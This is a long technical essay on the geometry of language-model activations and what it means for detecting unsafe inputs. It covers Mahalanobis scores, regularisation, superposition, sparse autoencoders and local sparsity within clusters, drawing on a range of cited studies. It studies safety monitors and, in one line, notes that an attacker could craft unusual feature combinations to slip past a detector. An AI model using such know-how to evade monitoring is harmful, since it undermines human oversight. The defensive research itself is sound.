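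Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the estimates do not measure intrinsic dimension. This matters because many of the difficulties with distances and densities would be much milder if activations had about 20 dimensions. They prove that a map that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, as a network layer does, cannot raise the true dimension. Yet in their test with 10,000 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimates rose in the early layers. Strictly speaking, the true dimension is zero in every layer, because token sequences can be listed one by one and so produce only isolated points.

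The dimension of zero matters little in practice for a detector, which works with finite samples at finite distances. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimators are biased downwards and that the bias grows drastically with the true dimension, so an estimate of 20 is compatible with a much higher true dimension. The estimates also rose and fell across layers almost exactly as the entropy of the variances did. They may therefore mostly reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions, which can already be computed from the covariance matrix.

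The estimated dimension also depends on which texts are in the sample. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 Wikipedia passages ending in a noun with 10,000 ending in a preposition. In Qwen3-8B, the noun passages had the higher estimated dimension. The order reversed when each sample had 25 different final words, with 400 passages for each word.

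They attribute this to activations clustering by final word. If each final word occurs m times and the estimator uses the k nearest neighbours, then for k < m the neighbours can all end in the same word, and the estimate measures how activations for that word vary with context. For larger k, it increasingly measures differences between words. Osman and colleagues checked this on eight models. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours ended in the same word, though in the last layers the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples. A nearest-neighbour detector could also depend on the final word and score a response as unusual because its last word is rare.

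### Why a low dimension does not make detection easy

Covariance is easier to estimate when variance drops steeply across directions. The error of a sample covariance matrix, relative to the largest variance in any direction, is roughly √(ρ/n), where ρ is the total variance divided by the largest and n is the number of examples. With ρ = 50 and 5,000 examples, the error is roughly 10%, regardless of the number of coordinates. A modest sample is therefore enough to learn the main directions of variation without assuming sparsity.

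But an error of 10% of the largest variance can be many times the smallest one, and Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive to the directions with the smallest variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared distance as

y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

where yᵢ is the displacement from the mean along direction i. The directions with a small λᵢ are also where a limited sample does most damage, because the smallest sample variances are partly small by chance. In the earlier case of 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, displacements in the worst direction get about 110 times the weight they should.

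Even with the variances known exactly, a low effective dimension leaves the separation question open. Suppose normal activations are Gaussian, with variance 1 in 50 directions and about 0.0014 in the other 4,046, so that d90 is 50. One anomaly moves the activation by 5 in a large-variance direction. Another moves it by only 0.5 in a small-variance direction, which is still 13 standard deviations. At a 5% false positive rate, the standard scores catch these shares:

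| Score | Shift of 5, large-variance direction | Shift of 0.5, small-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 69% | 5% |
| Mahalanobis distance in the top 50 directions | 69% | 5% |
| Reconstruction error outside the top 50 | 5% | 64% |
| Mahalanobis distance in all directions | 9% | 63% |
| Top-50 distance and reconstruction error, each at 2.5% | 59% | 53% |

No single score catches both anomalies well. Running two scores side by side catches more than half of each, and needs no sparsity either.

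Experiments on images suggest that low-variance directions matter for detecting anomalies. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried to detect pictures of house numbers using the 512 final features of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The first nine principal components held about 70% of the variance. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.881 on those nine alone, 0.941 on the other 503 and 0.939 on all of them. When the task was to classify images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the first nine components gave 94.1% accuracy, the same as the full set, and the other 503 gave 20.5%. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) likewise found that the components with little variance in normal images were the ones needed to recognise anomalous images.

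These networks were trained to separate a fixed set of classes, which may push everything irrelevant to the classes into low-variance directions. A language model has no such classes, so the result may not apply to it.

### Ridge and shrinkage

The usual protection against badly estimated small variances is to make them larger. Ridge regularisation replaces the covariance matrix C with C + λI, where I is the identity matrix. The weight of direction i changes from 1/λᵢ to 1/(λᵢ + λ). Directions with a variance well above λ keep almost the same weight, while those well below it all get about the same weight as each other, as in Euclidean distance. Adding λI also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer examples than coordinates.

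The ridge makes the detector less sensitive to small shifts in small-variance directions. In the example above, a ridge of λ = 0.1 lowers the catch rate for the small-variance anomaly from 63% to 8%. It also raises the rate for the other anomaly from 9% to 68%, because the 4,046 small-variance directions now add much less noise. The ridge therefore helps determine which anomalies the detector can find, as well as preventing numerical problems.

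Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity:

(1 − a) C + a v I

Here v is the average variance and a lies between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses a from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the whole matrix. *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* (2022) uses Ledoit's shrinkage for Mahalanobis distance because it works well with far fewer examples than features. But large variances dominate the squared error, so a value of a that keeps this error low may be poor for detection. In the example, a = 0.1 lowers each large variance by about a tenth and nearly doubles each small one.

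Chen and colleagues tried ridge values from 0.00001 to 0.1 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and the smallest did best on all six models. That fits the idea that low-variance directions carry useful information in language models too. The evidence is weak, though, because the choice alone doesn't show how much worse a larger ridge would have done. The same ridge also has different effects in different models, since the typical size of an activation's coordinates varied by a factor of up to 34. And they selected the value by AUROC, which requires examples of unsafe inputs that a one-class detector would not have.

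Smaller samples needed more regularisation. Chen and colleagues also fitted a separate covariance matrix to each cluster of inputs, using 100 to 400 features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions). Detection worked best with the largest ridge they tried, 0.1, on five of the six models, and with 0.01 on the sixth. With a ridge of 0.001, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 across the models.

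### The case for doing without sparsity

This suggests an alternative to the sparsity explanation, which is that activations can be modelled because their variance is so uneven, and that a regularised Gaussian already uses this unevenness. The Gaussian takes little compute to fit and, as mentioned earlier, did fairly well in Chen and colleagues' own tests. If this explanation is right, a sparse autoencoder would require extra compute for training and introduce reconstruction errors without adding useful information.

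In a low-rank model, all inputs share one small set of directions, whereas in a sparse model, each input uses its own few directions from a large collection. If each input activated a random 100 of 4,096 perpendicular features, with independent strengths, it would lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. But the variance across inputs would be spread almost evenly over the whole space, and d90 would be close to 3,700, so no small set of shared directions could describe the data well. The variance of real activations is spread unevenly across directions, so both models could be partly right. Chen and colleagues measured d90 only for sparse autoencoder features, so their measurements don't show how uneven the raw activations were.

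Rotating the activation space would distinguish the two views. Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances stay the same under any rotation, with or without a ridge. But a random rotation generally turns a vector with 100 non-zero coordinates into one with 4,096, so it is no longer sparse. If the rival view is right, a detector built on particular feature directions should do no better than a well-regularised one that ignores them.

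## Sparse linear features as a description of activations

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are made up of particular feature directions. Researchers use the name for several claims of different strength, and a detector does not depend on all of them being true.

### What the hypothesis claims

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent meaningful concepts, called features, as directions in activation space (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports a feature that is strongly active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

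Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, separate this idea from the claim that few features are active at once. Suppose a layer with d coordinates has m features with vectors f₁ to f_m. Then an activation x is approximately

x ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + α_m f_m

where no strength αᵢ is negative and at most k of them are above zero. This combines three premises:

- Concepts are directions. Each feature has one fixed vector, and a stronger presence of the concept only makes its contribution longer.
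- Activations are sums. The contributions add up, and no feature changes the vector of another.
- Few features are active at once, so k is far below d.

Sparsity, the limit on k, makes the claim testable, because without it a large enough set of vectors can reproduce any activation exactly.

Deng and colleagues tested whether activations are sparse sums of features by fitting such sums to the activations of small language models and estimating how many features each activation needed. On artificial data, their estimates were accurate up to about 20 active features. By their estimates, the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of every model they tried were much sparser than Gaussian data, as were the activations in the later layers of four small BERT models. This is decent evidence that activations are not simply Gaussian, though the models were tiny by current standards.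 Deng and colleagues also warn that sparse data begin to look Gaussian when there are many more features than coordinates, as most researchers expect in large models.

### Superposition

Under the superposition hypothesis, m is also larger than d, so a layer represents more features than it has coordinates. The feature vectors then cannot all be perpendicular, and each feature slightly disturbs the measurement of others.

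Three features in a plane are enough to show why sparsity matters. Let their vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The measurement of a feature is the dot product of x with the feature's vector, with negative values replaced by zero. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the measurements are exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the measurements are positive for the right features but only half their actual strength. If all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and x is zero, just as if no feature were active.

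In high dimension there is far more room for directions that are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 at d = 4,096. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a bound for all pairs at once. If each coordinate of each vector is +1/√d or −1/√d at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ no dot product between two of the m vectors exceeds

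√( 2(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) / d )

in absolute value. For 16,384 vectors in 4,096 dimensions and δ = 0.01, this is 0.11, so every pair is within about 6 degrees of a right angle.

Small disturbances add up when many features are active. With 100 random features active at strength 1, the dot product for an inactive feature is a sum of 100 small terms with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If we count a feature as active when its dot product exceeds 0.5, we find nearly all of the 100 active features and about 11 false ones among the other 16,284. Errors practically disappear with 10 active features, but with 1,000 we find about 2,400 false features.

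### How many features a layer can hold

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. They distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Features are linearly represented if the activation x is a weighted sum of feature vectors. They are linearly accessible if, for each feature, a dot product with some probe vector recovers its strength to within an error ε. This error bound must hold for every combination of at most k active features with strengths between −1 and 1.

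If any method of recovery is allowed, an older result from compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) shows that

d of order k log(m/k)

is enough. One searches among all sets of strengths that would produce x and picks the one with the smallest total absolute strength. This search is not linear, and a single layer of a network cannot carry it out with dot products alone. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that

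d of order k² log m

is enough, and that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), provided that ε is not too small. The cost of linear access is therefore roughly a factor of k. In both cases d grows only with the logarithm of m, so for a fixed k the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions.

The upper bound follows from choosing feature vectors that are nearly perpendicular. If the dot product between any two feature vectors is below ε/k, then k active features together change any measurement by less than ε. Random vectors meet this condition once d is of order (k/ε)² log m.

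The lower bound must hold even when the probe vectors differ from the feature vectors. Garg and colleagues put the response of every probe to every feature into an m × m table. Each entry is a dot product of d-dimensional vectors, so the table has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. They show that if d is too small, any such table contains a probe that responds by more than ε/k in magnitude to at least 2k features other than its own. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the error above ε.

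For k = 100 and m = 16,384, k ln(m/k) is about 510 and k² ln m is about 97,000, ignoring constants. The larger number is not useful for a real layer, because 16,384 dimensions are enough to give each feature its own axis. With the constants from the proof of the upper bound, d = 4,096 guarantees an error below ½ for only about five active features. The calculation with 100 active features gave a much better result because it assumed that disturbances have random signs and mostly cancel. Typical inputs may well fit that assumption, but an attacker can search for unusual combinations of features that don't.

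Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to the linear probe does not change the order of the lower bound. This is relevant to sparse autoencoders, whose encoders consist of such probes.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the feature vectors from a sample of activations, without labels. For some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, it maps 4,096 coordinates to 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active on average. It works in three steps:

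1. The encoder computes z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E). For each feature, it takes the dot product of x with one row of W_E and adds a bias. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. A negative bias acts as a threshold that the dot product has to exceed.
2. The decoder computes x̂ = W_D z + b_D. Each feature has one column in W_D, and the decoder adds up the columns of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector.
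3. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m) over the sample.

The two matrices have about 134 million entries in total. Chen and colleagues fit them on activations from safe inputs only, so their dictionary of features is part of the model of normal data.

The sum of the strengths in the loss is the L1 penalty, which sets weak features to zero and shrinks strong ones. For a single feature whose vector has length 1 and whose true strength is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2 if a is above λ/2, and at z = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 0.08 becomes 0 and a strength of 1 becomes 0.9.

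Training could make every strength tiny and every decoder column very long, which would lower the penalty without making the strengths sparser. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its column. Other designs don't use an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

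The encoder and decoder use different vectors for the same feature. Garg and colleagues explain why the encoder's vector, which acts as a probe, can differ from the decoder's. Suppose that "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A probe along (1, 0) would also respond to "happy", whereas the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". A probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other features, so it may point in quite a different direction from its own feature's vector.

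SAEs also work on large models. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three averaged fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. But 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. A very large dictionary may therefore contain far fewer usable features than its size suggests.

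### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts do not have a single direction, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers used in addition lie on spirals in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B. In one kind of recurrent network, a token's position determines the size of its representation and not its direction, so the positions form layers like those of an onion.

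These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions. Its defenders usually reply with a weak version, in which only some features are. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute the weak version, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. They propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data for every claim.

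How well a linear probe works can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy at distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but 99% at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The layer also matters. Experiments find the clearest linear representations in intermediate layers, and nobody has yet explained why. The main theoretical arguments for such representations apply only to the last layer. Chen and colleagues' detector uses activations from mid-to-late layers, so they have to rely on measurements instead of this theory.

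A circle is not a serious problem for a detector, however. If the days of the week are seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, each day can have its own feature. The dot product between neighbouring days is about 0.62, so an encoder with a suitable threshold activates only the feature for the current day. This description is sparse and accurate, but it loses the order of the days, since Monday is now as far from Tuesday as from Thursday. Losing the order hinders someone studying how the model computes with dates, but it has little effect on a detector unless the anomaly is an unusual position between two days.

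### The part that SAEs leave out

The large errors that SAEs make are hard to reconcile with the premise that activations are sums of a few features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied these errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested the regressions on the rest.

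A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. Another linear function predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance of the error's squared length. We would not expect this if the errors were random noise. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues divide the error into the part that the linear function predicts and a nonlinear remainder. The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably contains features that the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear part stayed about constant as dictionary size grew by several orders of magnitude. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part,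 and its features were slightly harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear part is probably not made up of undiscovered linear features. If so, larger dictionaries will not remove it.

A weak encoder explains only a little of the error. Engels and colleagues kept the learned feature vectors but replaced the encoder with a search for the best combination of the same number of features. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged. Linear probes may need many more dimensions than nonlinear recovery in the worst case, but their limits do not seem to be the main cause of the error here.

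The same study offers some support for the hypothesis. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, and each feature is either absent or present at about its usual strength, then the activation's squared length is a sum of fixed contributions, which a linear function can predict. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function predicted the squared length of activations almost perfectly, but predicted that of the nonlinear error less well.

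An SAE's reconstruction errors affect anomaly detection as well as interpretation. Squared error gives more weight to directions with large variance, so a trained SAE tends to reconstruct poorly the small-variance directions that were very useful for detecting anomalies in Kamoi and Kobayashi's image experiments. A detector that scores only the active features cannot detect a change confined to the reconstruction error.

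But a detector can still score the reconstruction error separately. The regularity that Engels and colleagues found might help. If a linear function predicts 90% of the variance in the size of normal errors, subtracting the prediction reduces the standard deviation to about a third. An anomaly that makes the error larger than predicted would then stand out about three times as clearly. Engels and colleagues also suggest giving SAEs an extra channel for a small set of dense directions, which would combine the sparse description with a low-rank one.

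### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

If activations have one true set of features, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward network inside Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should regard the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

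Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if any feature vector in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, because the model, dictionary size and matching method all differed.

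Most features recurred either in nearly all runs or in almost none. Removing the stable features from the reconstruction did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more of them responded to superficial patterns such as capital letters or fragments of words. The individual vectors of unstable features changed from run to run, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs learned different axes for the same region of activation space.

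Whether this affects a detector depends on its score. Euclidean distance between reconstructions would change little, because it does not depend on the axes. The L1 distance between feature vectors, which Chen and colleagues use in one of their detectors, does depend on them. A displacement of length 1 along an axis has an L1 length of 1, but this becomes 1.41 if the axes turn by 45 degrees in a plane containing the displacement. The effect on their detector should be limited, because they use a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, which is the more consistent design, and score only the features that are most often active on normal data, which are more likely to be stable. Rare features are more of a concern, because an anomaly might show up in them.

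### Statistics of the data or features of the model

Some critics of SAEs object that even a perfectly stable dictionary could describe the statistics of the activations without describing what the model computes. An SAE is trained only on the activations at one layer, without information about how later layers use them.

Suppose later layers read a text's language and its politeness separately, along perpendicular unit vectors u and v. A polite French text has the activation u + v. A dictionary that contains u and v needs two features to represent it, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with a single "polite French" feature, along (u + v)/√2, needs only that feature, at a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so the L1 penalty favours the combined feature, even though later layers read the two properties separately.

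Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between forming a representation and using it. A linear probe can show that a layer contains information about a concept, but only an intervention on the activation can show that the model uses that information to produce its output. Many disputes about SAEs are about use. Explaining a model's behaviour, or changing it by altering a feature, requires evidence of use, which a sparse reconstruction of the activations does not provide.

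A one-class detector needs only formation, because it only has to describe normal activations well enough to detect departures from them. Combined features might even help. Suppose polite French texts are common in the normal sample and rude French texts are missing. A dictionary with separate features for language and tone would describe a rude French text entirely with familiar features, whereas a dictionary of combined features would have no feature for it and would probably reconstruct it badly.

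The objection still partly applies to detection. Activations reflect many regularities in the sampled text that the model never uses, such as similar phrasing across a benchmark's questions. An SAE will learn such a regularity if it helps with reconstruction, so a harmless request phrased differently could receive a high anomaly score even though the model handles it in the usual way.

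## Local sparsity

An SAE with 16,384 features turns a 4,096-dimensional activation into a vector four times as long. An input's support is the set of features that are non-zero for it. If 100 features are active for each input, there are about 2^875 possible supports, but a sample of 165,000 normal inputs contains fewer than 2^18 of them. Unless the supports follow some pattern, nearly every new input will have one that is absent from the sample.

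### Why pointwise sparsity is not enough

Pointwise sparsity means that each input has a small active support, but it doesn't limit how much the supports of two inputs can differ.

Suppose every input activated 100 of the 16,384 features at random, all at strength 1. Two inputs would then have 0.6 active features in common on average. Even the closest of 165,000 training inputs would usually share only six or seven of a new input's 100 features. The distance between two inputs would be about 14.1, with a standard deviation of 0.4% of that, so distances would be even more nearly equal than for the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian discussed earlier, where the spread was about 1%. Groups of inputs would not share a small set of features either. Any 50 inputs would together activate about 4,300 features, and 1,650 inputs (a hundredth of the sample) would activate practically all of them.

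Sparsity can confine activations to a small part of the space, as an example with eight feature directions in three dimensions shows. If only one feature can be active at a time, all activations lie on eight rays from the origin. If two can be active, activations lie on 28 flat wedges, one for each pair of features. If three can be active, the 56 combinations form solid cones, and sparsity no longer confines activations to thin sheets. A real model has many active features but far more coordinates, so the two-feature case is the closest analogy. Normal activations would lie on many intersecting low-dimensional sheets with mostly empty space between them.

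The midpoint between two activations on different sheets generally lies on neither sheet. If each activation has 100 active features and they share none, the midpoint has 200. Similarly, every feature that is active in any member of a cluster is also active in the cluster's mean, because SAE feature strengths are never negative and so cannot cancel. If the members have very different active features, the mean does not resemble the activation of any normal input.

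### The definition

Local sparsity means that the supports of similar inputs overlap so much that even their union is small. Let z(x) be the vector of SAE features for an input x, φ(x) its active support, and ρ a distance between feature vectors. The neighbourhood N_r(x) contains all normal inputs x′ with ρ(z(x), z(x′)) ≤ r. Chen and colleagues then define

s_loc = E | ⋃ φ(x′) |, with the union over all x′ in N_r(x)

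where E is the average over normal inputs x. They call the data locally sparse if s_loc is much smaller than the number of SAE features for some radius r that is "not small".

s_loc depends strongly on the radius r. At r = 0, the neighbourhood usually contains only x itself, so s_loc is the average number of active features per input. At a very large radius, the neighbourhood contains all normal inputs, and s_loc counts every feature that any of them activates. Pointwise sparse data are therefore always locally sparse at a small enough radius, but local sparsity is useful only if the neighbourhood also contains enough inputs to model. In practice, Chen and colleagues divide the normal data into 50 to 200 clusters with K-means, which assigns each input to the nearest of K centres, so the number of clusters replaces the radius. If there are too few clusters, the union of active features in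 each becomes large, and if there are too many, each has too few examples.

A union also counts features that only one member activates. Suppose all inputs in a cluster share 60 active features, and each also activates another 40 chosen at random from the rest of the dictionary. Fifty such inputs activate about 1,900 features between them, and 1,650 inputs activate about 16,100. By the definition, this cluster is not sparse, even though any two inputs share most of their active features. Counting only features active in at least 5% of the cluster's inputs would give 60.

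### Two clusters with equal pointwise sparsity

In a hypothetical example, a dictionary has 1,000 features, and each input activates ten of them. The inputs fall into two clusters, A and B. Each input in A activates features 1 and 2 at strength 50, and eight features chosen at random from 3 to 12 at strength 1. Each input in B activates features 13 and 14 at strength 50, and eight features chosen at random from 15 to 514 at strength 1.

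Two inputs in the same cluster are at most 4 apart, while inputs in different clusters are about 100 apart. The neighbourhood of radius 50 around any input is therefore that input's whole cluster.

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per input | 10 | 10 |
| Features in the union | 12 | 502 |
| Possible supports | 45 | 9 × 10^16 |
| d90 | 9 | 450 |
| Unfamiliar features in a new normal input, after 100 examples | 0 | 1.6 |

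If half the data belong to each cluster, s_loc is 257.

Suppose a detector flags any input with a feature that it has not yet seen in that cluster. After 100 examples from each cluster, it would raise almost no false alarms in A but would flag about 83% of normal inputs in B. After 1,000 examples, it would have seen all 502 features of B and would stop flagging normal inputs there. In this example, the detector can still learn the normal data when local sparsity is low, but it needs more examples to do so.

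### Shared features among neighbouring images

*Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) directly counted how many different features a group of similar inputs activates, though for images rather than language. The paper studies test-time training, which briefly trains a model on examples similar to each new input. The researchers trained an SAE on 512-coordinate embeddings of ImageNet photographs from the image model CLIP. It had 4,096 features, with 16 active for each image. For each test image, the 50 nearest training images activated about 180 different features in total.

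Fifty random supports of that size would cover about 730 features, so neighbouring images clearly share some. But the union is still 11 times as large as a single support. The 50 images have 800 active features in total, counting repeats, so each feature in the union is active in only 4.4 of the 50 images on average. Random supports are also a weak baseline, because some features are common across images and would make the supports of any 50 images overlap. A union over 50 randomly chosen images would be a fairer comparison.

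On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hübotter and colleagues used an SAE with 1,024 features, about 19 of which were active per image. Together, 100 neighbouring images activated about 145 features, whereas 100 random sets of 19 features would cover about 865. The overlap is greater than for photographs, which is unsurprising because digits are much simpler.

For each ImageNet neighbourhood, Hübotter and colleagues trained a classifier together with a mask that selects which features the classifier may use. The mask kept about 40 of the 180 features, and they mean this smaller set when they conclude that few concepts support a neighbourhood. Accuracy was 72.6%, about the same as for a local classifier trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the embeddings. A mask that kept only the test image's own active features gave 71.5%, hardly better than a single classifier for all images.

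A detector cannot discard the other 140 features on this evidence, because a feature that does not help to tell classes apart may still vary among normal inputs, and an anomaly may show up in it. The neighbourhoods of fifty images were also very small, at about 0.004% of the ImageNet training set, whereas an average cluster in the language-model experiments contains 0.5% to 2% of the normal data. Unions grow with the number of inputs, so we cannot infer from the image results how large they would be in clusters of that size.

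### Effective dimension within clusters

For language models, Chen and colleagues support local sparsity with measurements of the effective dimension d90. They computed it in three ways:

- on all 16,384 SAE features;
- on a global mask, which contains the k features that are most often active across all normal data;
- separately within each cluster, on the k features that are most often active in that cluster.

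| Model | Mask size k | All SAE features | Global mask | Median within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 400 | 72 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 400 | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 50 | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

The median d90 within clusters was 36 for Qwen2-1.5B and 40.5 for Ministral-8B. Chen and colleagues left out Gemma-4-26B because its mask had only 25 features, which caps d90 at 25. They also left out clusters with fewer than twice as many members as the mask has features, because a small sample also limits d90.

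The largest reduction in d90 comes before any clustering. If inputs activated random supports, d90 would be close to 14,700, but in LLaMA3-8B it is 72 over the whole dictionary. So either real supports are far from random, or a few strong features account for most of the variance. In both cases, a low-rank model could explain these values without any local structure.

Comparing the two masks is a better test of locality because both have the same number of features. In LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, d90 within clusters is about half its value on the global mask. In GPT-oss-20B, the two values are almost equal, so most of the reduction there comes from keeping only 50 features.

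One objection is that the same features determine the clusters, the masks and the measured dimension. K-means chooses clusters to reduce the variance within them, but this alone need not reduce d90. For example, if one of 100 independent Gaussian directions has variance 100 and the others have variance 1, d90 is 81. Cutting the data in half across the large direction lowers that direction's variance within each half to about 36, but d90 rises to 87 because the remaining variance is more evenly spread.

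The comparison is harder to interpret because each cluster has its own mask. Chen and colleagues note that the cluster masks are not subsets of the global mask, so the three columns describe different subspaces. Giving random groups of inputs their own masks would be a useful control. The most common features in a large random group should be nearly the same as in the whole sample, so its d90 should be near 51 in LLaMA3-8B. The clusters' much lower value of 22 suggests that similar inputs vary in fewer directions, at least among their most common features.

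Some of this similarity may come from the choice of data. The normal sample combines school mathematics, programming tasks, multiple-choice questions, general instructions and refusals. If a cluster consists mainly of answers from one benchmark, its low dimension could reflect that benchmark's uniform format. Conversations with real users may be more varied.

A lower dimension within clusters also does not necessarily make estimation easier, because each cluster has less data. Let r be the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, which is at most d90/0.9. In LLaMA3-8B, this bound is 80 for all SAE features and about 24 for a typical cluster. By the earlier rule of thumb, the relative error of a covariance estimate from n examples is roughly √(r/n). Using the bounds for r, this is about 2% for the whole sample of 165,000 and 12% for a cluster of 1,650. The error is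 larger within the cluster because the sample is 100 times smaller, while the bound on r is only about three times smaller. Clustering may still be worthwhile if the data consist of separate groups that a single Gaussian describes badly.

### Why d90 does not measure support size

The union of supports in a neighbourhood is at least as large as any one member's support, so s_loc is at least the average number of active features per input. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 66 active features in LLaMA3-8B and 227 in Qwen2-1.5B. The d90 values within clusters are much lower, at 22 and 36 respectively, so they cannot be estimates of s_loc.

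The two quantities can differ by far more than this. Suppose the two strong features in cluster B of the example also varied independently in strength, with a standard deviation of 7. They would account for about 93% of the variance, and d90 would fall from 450 to 2, although the union would still contain 502 features. A detector that modelled only the two main directions would capture almost nothing about the 500 weaker features.

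A mask can also hide a large union. Keeping only the 50 most common features in the original cluster B would lower d90 from 450 to about 44, because the mask removes most of the variation before the measurement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data varying along a single direction can involve every feature. They treat d90 as evidence about the relative concentration of variance, not as confirmation of all their theory's assumptions.

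Another measurement is closer to a count of shared features. In a typical cluster of LLaMA3-8B, about 70 of the 400 features in the global mask were active in more than half of the safe inputs. If inputs in these clusters activate about as many features as the average input, which activates 66, then these 70 features account for at least 35 of them on average. This is decent evidence that inputs in the same cluster share features, but it does not show that each cluster has its own set, because some features may be active in almost every cluster. An illustration in which each cluster's mask has 200 features gives some evidence that clusters differ, since the masks overlap only partly and together cover about 3,000 features.

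The detection results do not suggest that only the supports matter. Clustering inputs by which features were active, ignoring their strengths, gave a lower AUROC than ordinary Euclidean clustering on all five models with at least 8 billion parameters. Using a separate frequency mask for each cluster also did worse on average than using one global mask (AUROC 0.790 versus 0.904).

### Measuring local sparsity directly

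A direct test would be to centre neighbourhoods of several sizes on held-out normal inputs and plot the number of features in each neighbourhood's union against the number of neighbours. The most encouraging result would be a curve that levels off at a few hundred features even as neighbourhoods grow to thousands of inputs. If the curve kept climbing towards 16,384, local sparsity in the strict sense would hold only in neighbourhoods too small to be very useful.

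Two baselines would make the curve easier to interpret. One uses random groups of the same size, which show how much overlap comes from features that are common everywhere. The other uses shuffled data in which each feature keeps its overall frequency but is active independently of the others. If the real union is smaller than both baselines, similar inputs share more features than the features' frequencies explain.

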